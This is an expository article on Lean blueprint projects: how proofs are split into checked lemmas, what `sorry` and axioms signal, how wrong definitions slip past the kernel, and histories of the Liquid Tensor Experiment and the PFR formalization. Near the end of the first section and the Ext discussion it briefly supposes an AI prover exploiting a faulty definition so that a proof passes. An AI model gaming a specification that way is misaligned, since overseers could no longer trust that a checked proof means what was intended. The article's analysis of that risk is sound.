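# Blueprint projects in Lean and what a fully checked theorem guarantees

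## How a theorem is split into lemmas that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Lean, which is also a programming language, is the one mathematicians use most; others include Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar. According to Lean's reference manual, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians now use Lean on proofs too long for one person to formalize. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 28 contributors and 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean code in the project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series.

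The planners of a blueprint project split a large proof into lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one), publish the list, and let other people prove the lemmas in any order. A small example is the theorem that n(n+1)(n+2) is divisible by 6 for every natural number n. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the product is 6, 24 and 60.

On paper the proof needs three lemmas:

- The product is divisible by 2, because one of n and n+1 is even.
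- The product is divisible by 3, because one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3.
- 2 and 3 have no common factor (other than 1).

The final step combines the lemmas. The product is even, so it equals 2a for some integer a. Since 3 divides 2a and has no factor in common with 2, it must divide a, so a = 3b and the product is 6b. This step fails without the third lemma. For example, 4 is divisible by both 2 and 4, which share a factor, but it isn't divisible by 8.

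### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, much as a programmer treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the type of an expression and compares it with the statement. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of a guide to Lean's type checker, lists only a few parts: a table of named definitions and theorems, machinery for substitution, and procedures for finding an expression's type and for deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition.

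People rarely write the expressions that the kernel checks. They write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and each tactic builds a piece of the proof. Tactics can be complicated and full of bugs, but the Lean manual explains that this matters little for soundness, because the kernel checks everything they build and rejects invalid proofs. The kernel itself could still have a bug, but a small kernel is easier to get right, and other people can write independent checkers for the same proofs, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

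Almost every project builds on existing work, usually the community library Mathlib. Rothgang reported in August 2026 that Mathlib had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions (many of them generated automatically) from 770 contributors. The little theorem about 6 can use Mathlib's definitions of "divides" and "has no common factor with", as well as its general rule for combining two divisibility facts.

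### Proving a theorem from lemmas nobody has proved

Here is the whole plan as a Lean file. The sign ∣ means "divides" and ℕ is the set of natural numbers.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem div_by_two (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem div_by_three (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem no_common_factor : Nat.Coprime 2 3 := by
  sorry

theorem div_by_six (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
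  have h := Nat.Coprime.mul_dvd_of_dvd_of_dvd
    no_common_factor (div_by_two n) (div_by_three n)
  exact h
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. All three lemmas have one, so nobody has proved anything about 2 or 3 yet. The last theorem's proof contains no `sorry`. It passes the three lemmas by name to Mathlib's joining rule, and the kernel accepts it because it needs only a lemma's statement to use the lemma. Lean prints a warning at each of the three lemmas but not at the theorem.

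Using `sorry` in place of a missing proof is convenient but can be a little misleading. In the usual editor, blue check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and Lean's developers warn that this happens even when a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`. At this stage the file proves only that the product is divisible by 6 if the three lemmas hold.

To find out whether the "if" is still there, one asks Lean for the theorem's axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three standard ones:

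- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from anything that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group objects into classes, related objects land in the same class.

`sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which "can be used to prove anything", according to the Lean manual's chapter *Axioms*. The chapter also gives a two-line example that assumes a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it. The command `#print axioms div_by_six` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list currently includes `sorryAx`, but only standard axioms should remain once contributors have filled the three holes.

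### The blueprint

The Lean file is enough of a plan for a proof with three lemmas, but people working on a proof with several hundred need a separate overview, and many of those who understand the mathematics don't read Lean. In 2020 the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote the software that most projects now use to create this overview. He made it for the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized the theorem that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if it is allowed to pass through itself.

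A blueprint is an ordinary mathematical text in LaTeX (the typesetting language of mathematics) with a few extra tags that tie each definition and lemma to its Lean counterpart. The entry for the theorem about 6 might look like this:

```latex
\begin{theorem}
  \label{thm:six} \lean{div_by_six} \leanok
  For every natural number $n$, the product
  $n(n+1)(n+2)$ is divisible by $6$.
\end{theorem}
\begin{proof}
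  \leanok \uses{lem:two, lem:three, lem:coprime}
  The product is divisible by $2$ and by $3$,
  which have no common factor.
\end{proof}
```

Massot explains the tags in the documentation on the *Lean blueprints* page of PyPI, the public repository for Python software. `\lean` gives the name of the Lean theorem. `\uses` lists the entries that this one depends on, separately for the statement and the proof. With `\leanok`, the writer claims that the formal version exists. This tag also appears separately for the statement and the proof, since a project can have a statement in Lean long before it has a proof.

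From the `\uses` tags the software draws the dependency graph, with boxes for definitions, ovals for lemmas and theorems, and arrows for what uses what. The example has four ovals, with an arrow from each lemma to the theorem. Colours show how far each node has got. These are the defaults, applied to the theorem about 6:

| State of the node | Colour | What it means for the theorem about 6 |
|---|---|---|
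| Not ready | Orange border | The plan needs more work on paper first |
| Ready to state | Blue border | Lean has every definition that the statement needs |
| Stated | Green border | `div_by_six` exists in Lean, perhaps with `sorry` as its proof |
| Ready to prove | Light blue fill | Lean has the statements of all three lemmas |
| Proved | Light green fill | The final step is complete; the lemmas may still contain `sorry` |
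| Fully proved | Dark green fill | The final step and all three lemmas are complete |

A dark green border marks something that is already in Mathlib. It often surprises newcomers that a theorem is "ready to prove" as soon as the lemmas it depends on are stated, so work on the final step can begin before those lemmas are proved.

Terence Tao (2023), who was then leading the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, wrote that a contributor can prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument, and that someone who does understand it can improve the blueprint without knowing much Lean. He called this "decoupling". Many of the Carleson project's 28 contributors, for example, were undergraduates or had a background outside analysis. De Moura, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager who sets the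 architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

Projects fill in their dependency graphs in different patterns. The blog post *How to (actually) prove it* replays the graphs of several projects from their version histories. Tao's graph grew in bursts, as if someone had sketched a stretch of the proof for others to formalize. The sphere eversion graph grew as separate clusters of finished nodes that contributors later joined.

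The colours are easy to misread, because people write the `\leanok` and `\uses` tags by hand in Massot's software. One of the software's commands checks that every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but it doesn't compare the tags with the proofs. In *Actual graph*, Massot (2021) posted a second graph extracted from Lean itself and told colleagues that the blueprint's graph shows what human beings *think* the dependencies are.

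The blueprint and the Lean code sometimes disagree. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that reads dependencies and missing proofs directly from the Lean code, which they ran on five large projects. The discrepancies they found included a lemma in the Carleson blueprint that no proof used (a related one had replaced it) and a lemma in a project on Brownian motion that the blueprint wrongly showed as unused. Errors like these can waste a volunteer's time, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel never reads the blueprint.

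### Three faults in a plan

Suppose the planner of the little theorem writes "divisible by 4" instead of "divisible by 2". The final step still works, because 4 and 3 have no common factor, so the product is divisible by 12 and therefore by 6. The kernel accepts the argument, and the top node turns light green. But the lemma is false, since at n = 1 the product is 6, which 4 doesn't divide. Nobody will ever prove it (barring a flaw in Lean's logic or its kernel), so `sorryAx` will stay on the theorem's list of axioms.

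A false lemma can't make Lean accept a false theorem, but it can waste contributors' time. The graph shows false lemmas and hard ones in the same light blue, and Lean doesn't distinguish them until someone finds a counterexample, for instance by trying n = 1.

Zhu and colleagues ran into this with a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, drafted the lemmas with `sorry` for their proofs, and Aristotle, an AI prover, tried to fill them in. After one round of revision Aristotle had proved all but three. When the researchers looked at those, they found that the draft used the ordinary derivative for a function on a closed interval, where the ends allow only a one-sided derivative. They corrected the affected statements, which made the lemmas true, and proved the rest by hand. Asking GPT-5 Pro to "refine" the plan had not reliably fixed the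 cause, partly because all it got back from the prover was a list of unsolved nodes. Still, the damage was local, and the lemmas that Aristotle had already proved remained available. (This is a single case, and the team picked the theorem partly because it breaks up naturally.)

A lemma can also be true but too weak for the step that uses it. If the blueprint said "2 and 3 are different numbers" instead of "2 and 3 have no common factor", the lemma would be easy to prove and its node would turn green. But the joining rule needs a proof that the numbers have no common factor, and different numbers can share one, as 2 and 4 did above. Lean would report an error at the final step, which would stay unproved until somebody supplied the missing fact.

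If the lemmas don't together imply the theorem, the planner can discover this much sooner than a false lemma, provided they write the final step early. With `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, they can find the gap on the first day, before anyone has spent a month proving the lemmas. That seems to me the best argument for stating everything first, though it only works if the statements are right.

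The third fault is a wrong definition. Suppose the project doesn't use Mathlib's "divides" and writes its own:

```lean
def Divides (a b : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ c r, b = a * c + r
```

This means "a divides b if b equals a times some c, plus some r". The author was thinking of division with remainder and forgot to require that r be zero. Under this definition every number divides every number (take c = 0 and r = b), so 7 divides 10. The lemmas about 2 and 3 now have one-line proofs, as does the false lemma about 4. The proof of the theorem about 6 compiles with no `sorry` and no unusual axiom, and the theorem's node turns dark green, but the file proves only that n(n+1)(n+2) leaves some remainder on division by 6.

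No check on the proof can catch this, because nothing is wrong with the proof. The developers of Lean keep the two matters apart in the manual: whether a theorem has a valid proof is one question, and what its statement means is another. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, has the short version, "provable is not faithful", where a faithful statement is one that says what the mathematician meant. Rothgang, listing the attractions of refereeing a paper that comes with a certified proof, adds that the referee would still have to review the definitions. (There are other ways for a check to mislead, some of which involve code written to deceive.)

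Missing arrows in the graph can sometimes be a sign that a lemma is wrongly stated. Zhu and colleagues report that Tao noticed such a lemma, connected with a problem of Paul Erdős, because its AI-generated proof used none of the lemmas around it. A proof like that may be a clever shortcut, or the statement may be weaker than anyone intended, and it took a person to tell which. With the faulty `Divides`, the proof of the theorem about 6 would also have bypassed the surrounding lemmas.

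### Certified decomposition

Certified decomposition means splitting a task so that people can check each part and also check that the parts combine into the whole. The second check is rare. A company can inspect every chapter of a consultant's report and still have no procedure for certifying that the chapters together answer its question. In Lean, the combination is another proof, and the kernel checks the combined result, `div_by_six`, the same way it checks a part such as `div_by_two`.

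Blueprint projects appear to meet five conditions that make this possible:

1. Someone states the goal formally in advance. Contributors know from the start which Lean statement they are working towards.
2. Each part has a checkable statement. "2 divides n(n+1)(n+2)" leaves no room for dispute about whether a submitted proof is good enough.
3. The kernel checks the combination as strictly as it checks the parts.
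4. Parts affect one another only through their statements. It makes no difference to the theorem about 6 whether the proof of `div_by_two` is elegant or hideous, or whether a student or an AI prover wrote it.
5. A contributor can replace a failed part alone. If an attempt at `div_by_three` comes to nothing, the work on `div_by_two` stands.

The fourth and fifth conditions need some qualification. Lemmas share definitions, so correcting the faulty `Divides` means rechecking every lemma that mentions it. And a part can be replaced on its own only if its statement stays the same. A new proof of a lemma affects nothing else, but changing the statement from "divisible by 4" back to "divisible by 2" also affects the final step, which used the pair 4 and 3. Lean at least reports where an old proof no longer works. The first condition matters most, and the computer helps least with it, because a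 fully formal goal can still be the wrong one.

This matters for proposals to use powerful AI only through answers that come with a proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that mathematical proof is the best tool people have for controlling artificial general intelligence, because no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is, and because proofs are easy to check. In a strict version of the idea, people choose the theorem, the AI submits a proof, and a simple checker accepts or rejects it. That is enough for a theorem like the one about 6. A useful guarantee about a large piece of software would probably need thousands of lemmas, and whoever asked for it would want assurance about the whole without reading the parts. Blueprint projects are evidence that this is possible in mathematics, where people can state what they want unusually precisely.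 They give much less assurance that people will state the right theorem. A checker that accepts a human proof about the faulty `Divides` will also accept an AI's, and an AI that drafts the definitions as well as the proofs could also get the definitions wrong.

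## The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a theorem its author wanted checked

In July 2019 Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, spent a week working out a proof almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he finished it on the Friday despite a hangover, because he doubted he could rebuild the argument after a weekend away. He wrote it down that November. A year later he still wasn't certain the proof was right, and he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, whether a computer could check it.

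On 5 December 2020, in *Liquid tensor experiment* on Buzzard's blog, Scholze (2020) publicly challenged users of proof assistants to formalize the theorem, which he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important theorem so far and wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and as far as he knew, every study group reading his work with Clausen had stopped short of this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when wrong, because top mathematicians had once approved his proof of another conjecture before it turned out to contain a fatal error.

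Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg who later led the project, had asked Scholze for a public statement. He feared spending two years on the check only to hear that everybody already believed the theorem because Scholze had proved it.

### What the theorem means

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing nearness in mathematics, with what they call condensed sets, because they say topology and algebra mix badly. Take the real numbers with their usual nearness, and a second copy in which every number is isolated from the others. The map that sends each number in the isolated copy to itself in the usual one is continuous, reaches every number and never merges two. In ordinary algebra, a map like this would make the two copies equivalent. Here they differ, but the usual algebraic measures of the difference are zero. With condensed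 sets, the difference appears as an object that isn't zero even though it has only one point.

We specify a condensed set by how profinite sets map into it. A profinite set is a limit of finite sets. The infinite decimals 0.a₁a₂a₃… are an example, since there are ten choices for the first digit, a hundred for the first two, and so on. If we glue together the decimals that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, we get the interval from 0 to 1.

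For this to be a serious replacement, analysis with real numbers has to work in it, which requires certain "Ext groups" to be zero. Ext groups describe the ways of building a larger object out of two smaller ones. For example, the group ℤ/2 has elements 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of it can be placed side by side to form pairs (a, b), or combined into ℤ/4, the numbers 0 to 3 added as on a four-hour clock. In ℤ/4, 0 and 2 form one copy of ℤ/2, and dividing by it leaves the other. These are the only two ways, so Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ/2) has two elements. When Ext¹ is zero, the objects can only be placed side by side. Ext², Ext³ and so on describe longer chains of objects in a similar way.

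The theorem takes real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1 and states that

Extⁱ(ℳ_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1,

where:

- S is any profinite set.
- ℳ_p′(S) is the space of p′-measures on S. On a finite set, a p′-measure gives each point a real weight w, and its size is the sum of the |w|^p′. For a profinite set one takes a limit of these spaces.
- V is a p-Banach space: a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|^p. With p = 1, this is an ordinary Banach space.

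Roughly, then, gluing these two kinds of space together gives nothing new, even among condensed groups, which include many strange objects. A vector space is "liquid" if every map to it from a profinite set S extends uniquely to the p′-measures on S, for every p′ below p. The theorem implies that liquid vector spaces behave well algebraically. Clausen and Scholze had first hoped to use ordinary measures, with exponent 1, but a known way of combining Banach spaces (the Ribe extension) produces a space outside the class they wanted.

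Real numbers don't break up neatly into profinite pieces, so Scholze replaced them with series in a variable T with whole-number coefficients. Setting T = 1/10 turns these series back into real numbers, much as with decimals. He then had to track sizes through a long algebraic argument, choosing a hierarchy of constants in the right order. The central estimate repeats the pattern "for all, there exists" three times, and he called it possibly "the most logically involved statement I have ever proved".

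### Eighteen months of work

Scholze told Commelin that the ingredient he was unsure about was Theorem 9.4 of his lecture notes. Commelin recalls in his slides, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023), making it the first target. The contributors nicknamed it a "sub-boss" in the README of the Lean community's *lean-liquid* repository, and split the project into proving Theorem 9.4 and proving that it implies the theorem in the challenge. Theorem 9.4 was like a lemma in the small example about divisibility by 6, and the rest of the project was like the final step, but enormous in size.

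The split let work on Theorem 9.4 start before anyone had built condensed sets or Ext in Lean, because the theorem is about estimates for normed groups and mentions neither. Commelin needed about a month just to state the theorem. In *liquid tensor experiment*, a message to the community's chat on 20 January 2021, Commelin (2021) announced the repository and the formal statement, which he had worked on with Adam Topaz and Buzzard. *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, Commelin and Massot, 2023) expanded the lecture notes into the plan on paper.

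According to the README, the team announced a proof of Theorem 9.4 on 28 May 2021. Quanta Magazine reported that Commelin typed the last keystroke at 1:10 a.m. on 29 May, and the dates may differ only because of time zones. Nature reported that on 5 June, exactly six months after the challenge, Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that the main part of the experiment had succeeded.

Getting from Theorem 9.4 to the full theorem took another year, largely because it needed general theory that nobody had yet put into Lean. The Lean community's progress report from that period, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, describes some of this work. Scott Morrison contributed a general definition of Ext to Mathlib. Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups form an "abelian category", a setting where the usual algebra works. Filippo Nuccio worked on the spaces of measures.

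The project ended on 14 July 2022 during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island, at 15:46:13 according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). The announcement credits Commelin as leader, Scholze for continuous mathematical support, Topaz for a great deal of the algebra, and 16 other people for work on the formalization. (Commelin's slides put the number of contributors at about 15.) The last line of the formal statement looks very much like the one on paper:

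```lean
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

The code is in Lean 3, which Lean 4 has since replaced. Contributors to a Lean community chat (2023) were adding condensed sets to Mathlib and hoped to port some of the old material.

### Proving a lemma without knowing what it is for

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, use the software engineering idea of an abstraction boundary to explain how people could contribute to a proof that almost nobody understood. An abstraction boundary separates how people use an object from how it was constructed. Mathematicians rely on such boundaries all the time. Someone who proves a theorem from the axioms for groups doesn't need to know whether the group consists of permutations or matrices.

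The team often wrote down the boundary before there was anything behind it. In Lean, `sorry` can stand in for a missing object as well as a missing proof:

```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

With this line, the team asserted that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category and left the proof for later. Everyone could start using the consequences at once. Somebody could then split the missing proof into smaller statements, such as the existence of kernels and of finite products, for others to prove.

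They could treat Ext in the same way, first writing an empty definition and then a specification, or "spec", listing the properties Ext should have. For example, Ext⁰(X, Y) should be the group of maps from X to Y, and the Ext groups of related objects should fit into a "long exact sequence", which lets one work out a group from its neighbours. As long as the definition is empty, contributors can use only the spec, so their proofs can't depend on incidental details of how Ext is constructed. Commelin and Topaz describe a loop in which contributors choose a target, write its spec, break both into simpler parts and treat each part as a new target.

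This helped when the team discovered that they needed Ext for whole sequences of objects and had to change a definition that already worked. Proofs that used only the spec should still work after such a change, and Lean reports the ones that don't. But Commelin (2022) admits in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that the team sometimes had to rework large proofs or libraries, and that "it was painful".

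In May 2021, for example, Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student at Cambridge, joined after seeing Commelin's request for a proof of Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own work in combinatorial geometry. He spent a week formalizing it. In the chat thread *lessons learned*, Commelin (2021) asked contributors to record what they had noticed. Damiano Testa answered that the list of lemmas marked `sorry` had been one of the driving forces of the project, and he advised others to dive in and start proving one.

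Even Commelin began without understanding the whole proof. His attempts to follow it on paper "all failed dramatically", and he credits Lean with helping him to understand it gradually. The project still needed people who understood much more than one lemma. Commelin chose the pieces, and Scholze was on the chat throughout to explain his argument. The experiment is good evidence that most contributors to a large proof can work on their own part without understanding the whole, but it doesn't show that a project can do without a planner or an author who answers questions.

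### Could Ext have been zero?

After finishing, the team joked that they could have "accidentally" defined Ext to be zero, which would have made the final theorem true but worthless. A subtler mistake, such as one that made every condensed abelian group trivial, would have had the same effect. This is the same problem as the faulty `Divides`, but on a far larger scale, because the statement depends on several thousand definitions, according to Commelin and Topaz. Most come from Mathlib and some from the project itself. Commelin considers it unrealistic to check them all by hand.

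So the team tested them. Topaz describes the tests in the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*. They fill five short files, written for mathematicians who have hardly used Lean:

| Object | What the team proved about the Lean version |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | They are an ordered field without gaps, and any other such field matches them in exactly one way |
| Condensed abelian groups | They are exactly the objects that satisfy the expected gluing condition, written out in full |
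| Measures | The space agrees with a separate description of measures as functions on continuous functions |
| p-Banach spaces | They have the expected scaling rule and triangle inequality, and a standard space of sequences is an example |
| Ext | Ext⁰ gives maps, Ext is "universal", and Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n for n ≠ 0 |

Commelin and Topaz compare this to the duck test, by which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. They call it inference to the best explanation, which is weaker than proof.

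The tests vary a lot in strength. With n = 2, the calculation in the last row gives the two groups of four elements from earlier. Since ℤ/2 isn't zero, this excludes the possibility raised in the joke, but it is only a spot check on ordinary groups. Ext would have passed it even if every condensed group had been trivial. A different test rules that out by showing that the condensed group built from V consists of the continuous functions from each profinite set to V.

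Universality is a much stronger test than a spot check. Any two constructions that have this property and the same Ext⁰ must agree, so it determines Ext completely, as the first row does for the real numbers. But readers also have to read the definition of "universal", part of which the team had to write because Mathlib didn't have it yet. Tests like these replace a long list of definitions with a shorter, more familiar one that people still have to read. If the person who writes a definition misunderstands the concept, they can build the same misunderstanding into the tests.

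The Lean version differs from the original in one respect. Clausen and Scholze bound the size of the profinite sets they allow, while the team used universes, Lean's built-in levels of size, which brings their objects closer to a variant by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. Topaz says so, but a reader who compared only the final line with the paper would miss it. Variants of a definition can also differ in substance. In a 2021 Lean community chat, Topaz asked whether three ways of defining condensed objects agree without further assumptions about the setting, and Scholze answered "No".

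Commelin and Topaz add that, in practice, a definition rarely makes a theorem true for silly reasons, because an honest mathematician writes a formal proof with the intended objects in mind. That seems right for this project, where people spent much of the second half proving things about Ext and condensed groups and would probably have noticed if Ext had been suspiciously easy to compute. The argument is less reassuring for a proof from an AI prover, which may exploit a faulty definition without anyone noticing.

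### What Scholze learned

Commelin's slides reproduce the answers Scholze gave after the team proved Theorem 9.4. He said the written proof was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions. One day he "was sweating a little bit" over a subtlety about norms on quotients, which turned out to need only minor changes. One hypothesis of a lemma also had a problem. The team fixed both problems quickly, but Scholze had worried about this kind of oversight because the argument might have failed if a step had needed very different constants.

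Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he didn't understand why he had to leave the real numbers for series in T, and he asked other mathematicians whether they could avoid this detour. He found the explanation through Gordan's lemma, the result in convex geometry that Mehta had formalized. Seeing how much convex geometry the proof needed made him realize that the detour turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

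The team simplified one step of the proof. The original used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team wrote down the properties that the proof needed from these resolutions and found that an easier object, MacLane's Q′ construction, was good enough. To use it, they needed a lemma that they couldn't find in the literature. Writing the spec first showed them how little of the original object the proof needed.

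After the project ended, Scholze compared its two halves. During the work on Theorem 9.4, he saw the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips, which "radically changed" his confidence in the argument. The second half, which produced the complete formal theorem, added nothing to his confidence, though he joked that it was already at 100%. He thought it unfeasible to check all the definitions in such a project, and said it is easier to become convinced that the ideas are enough for a proof than to be certain that every definition in the statement is right.

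## The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, a new result checked in three weeks

The Liquid Tensor Experiment ended three years after Scholze found his proof. In November 2023 Terence Tao and a group of volunteers set out to formalize a theorem that he and three co-authors had just announced. They finished in about three weeks, before the four submitted their paper to a journal.

### What the theorem states

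The theorem is about strings of n bits. To add two strings, one adds each position separately, with 1 + 1 = 0 and no carrying. Mathematicians write F₂ⁿ for the set of all such strings with this addition. If A is a set of strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A, and |A| is the number of strings in A.

If A is a subspace (it contains 0 and the sum of any two of its members), then A + A is just A again. If A is a random collection in a large enough space, nearly all the sums are different, and A + A is about |A|/2 times as large as A. The theorem concerns sets near the first extreme. Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023), in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved the following:

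If A is a non-empty subset of F₂ⁿ and |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then A lies in the union of at most 2K¹² cosets of some subspace H with |H| ≤ |A|.

A coset is a shifted copy of H. For K = 2 the bound is 8,192 cosets, however large A is. Conversely, if r cosets of H cover A, then r(r−1)/2 + 1 cosets cover A + A. So, up to a power of K, the sets with few sums are those that a few cosets of a subspace can cover.

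Imre Ruzsa, who credited the conjecture to Katalin Marton, proved a bound of 2K² × 2^(K⁴). At K = 10 that number has about 3,000 digits, while the new bound is 2 trillion. The "polynomial" in the conjecture's usual name, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), refers to this improvement.

### Ruzsa distance

Gowers and his co-authors worked with random variables instead of sets. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the value of X is: it is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the probabilities p of the possible values. A variable that is uniform on m values has entropy log₂ m, so entropy takes over the role of (the logarithm of) a set's size. The Ruzsa distance between X and Y is

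d[X;Y] = H(X′ − Y′) − ½H(X′) − ½H(Y′),

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. A copy has the same distribution as the original.

For example, let e₁ be the string with a 1 only in the first position and e₂ the string with a 1 only in the second, and let X and Y both be uniform on {0, e₁, e₂}. Each has entropy log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Subtraction in F₂ⁿ is the same as addition, so of the nine equally likely pairs, three give 0, two give e₁, two give e₂ and two give e₁ + e₂. The entropy of the difference is

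⅓ log₂ 3 + 3 × (2/9) log₂(9/2) ≈ 1.975 bits,

and the distance is 1.975 − 1.585 = 0.39 bits.

X and Y have the same distribution here, so X is 0.39 bits away from itself, whereas an ordinary distance from a point to itself is always zero. The distance d[X;X] is zero only when X is uniform on a coset of a subspace, such as {0, e₁}, where the sum of two copies is again uniform on {0, e₁}. This makes d[X;X] useful as a measure of how far X is from being uniform on such a coset. If X is uniform on a set A with |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then d[X;X] is at most log₂ K. In the example, A + A has four elements, so K = 4/3 and the bound is about 0.415 bits.

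### One path through the graph

The Ruzsa triangle inequality is one of the lower nodes in the project's dependency graph:

d[X;Y] ≤ d[X;Z] + d[Z;Y].

After writing out the definition for independent X, Y and Z and cancelling, one has to prove that H(X−Y) ≤ H(X−Z) + H(Z−Y) − H(Z). An arrow leads here from a standard fact called submodularity, which holds for any three random variables P, Q and R:

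H(P,Q,R) + H(R) ≤ H(P,R) + H(Q,R).

If P = X−Z, Q = Y and R = X−Y, then P, Q and R together determine X, Y and Z, so the first term is H(X) + H(Y) + H(Z). The pair (Q,R) carries the same information as (X,Y), so the last term is H(X) + H(Y). The pair (P,R) carries the same information as X−Z and Y−Z, so its entropy is at most H(X−Z) + H(Y−Z). Cancelling H(X) + H(Y) leaves the inequality.

The blueprint needs two nodes for this inequality. In the chapter *Entropic Ruzsa calculus*, Tao first states it for variables on a common probability space. A second lemma, which few mathematicians would write down, extends it to variables that may live on different spaces by replacing them with independent copies.

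The next node on the path is the entropy version of the theorem. For any two random variables X₀ and Y₀ in F₂ⁿ there is a subspace H with

d[X₀;U_H] + d[Y₀;U_H] ≤ 11 d[X₀;Y₀],

where U_H is uniform on H. As *Entropy version of PFR*, another chapter of the blueprint, lays out, the proof begins with a score for every pair of variables:

τ[X;Y] = d[X;Y] + η d[X₀;X] + η d[Y₀;Y], with η = 1/9.

A pair has a low score if its members are close to each other and haven't strayed far from X₀ and Y₀. Besides the triangle inequality, the entropy version relies on three main nodes:

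- Some pair (X, Y) has the lowest possible score.
- For that pair, d[X;Y] = 0.
- If d[X;Y] = 0, there is a subspace H with d[X;U_H] = d[Y;U_H] = 0.

The second is the main part of the paper. Let k = d[X;Y]. One can build new pairs from independent copies of X and Y, for instance by adding copies together or by fixing the value of such a sum. None of the new pairs can score lower than the minimum, so three particular sums of copies must be almost independent of one another once the total of all four copies is known. The three sums also add up to 0, because 1 + 1 = 0. Together, these two facts make it possible to construct one more pair, whose score gives k ≤ (8η + η²)k. With η = 1/9 the factor is 73/81, which is less than 1, so k must be 0.

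By the triangle inequality, X₀ is as far from X as from U_H, and Y₀ is as far from Y as from U_H. The pair with the lowest score therefore scores η(d[X₀;U_H] + d[Y₀;U_H]). This is at most the score of the pair (Y₀, X₀), which is (1 + 2η)d[X₀;Y₀]. Dividing by η gives the constant 1/η + 2, which is 11.

The last arrow leads to the theorem about sets. Let X₀ and Y₀ both be uniform on A. The distance between them is at most log₂ K, so the distance from U_H to X₀ is at most (11/2) log₂ K. The sizes of A and H therefore differ by a factor of at most K¹¹, and some coset of H contains at least √(|A||H|)/K^(11/2) elements of A. Ruzsa's covering lemma, which was already in Mathlib, turns this overlap into a cover of A by at most K^(13/2)√(|A|/|H|) cosets of H. If H is no larger than A, the square root is at most K^(11/2), so the cover has at most K¹² cosets. If H is larger, cutting it into cosets of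 a smaller subspace introduces the factor of 2. The exponent 12 is thus the constant 11 from the entropy version plus 1.

### From 12 November to 5 December

Tao launched the project on 12 November 2023 with Yaël Dillies, who was already formalizing another result in combinatorics and had the software running within 48 hours. *Blueprint is starting!* (Tao, 2023) announced a partial plan and its graph on 15 November. Tao began with the paper's two appendices. The first contains the basic facts about entropy and Ruzsa distance, and the second is a one-page argument deriving the theorem about sets from the entropy version. Volunteers could formalize the second appendix as soon as someone had stated the entropy version in Lean, so work could start at both ends of the graph at once.

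Ruzsa distance was still a stub, an entry with a name and a description but no content. Tao pointed out that people might start before the distance was defined if he wrote down the lemmas it should satisfy, much as the liquid tensor team had done with Ext. Massot advised him to keep writing the plan and stating lemmas, and warned that some statements would be slightly wrong, or correct but not exactly what a later step needed. By the next day, Tao had only one section of the paper left to add. Later that month, Tao (2023) wrote that he had taken the plan largely from the paper and written it before most of the Lean code. He thought this was possible because the project was short and elementary. For a larger project, he expected a sizeable group would have to develop the blueprint alongside the code.

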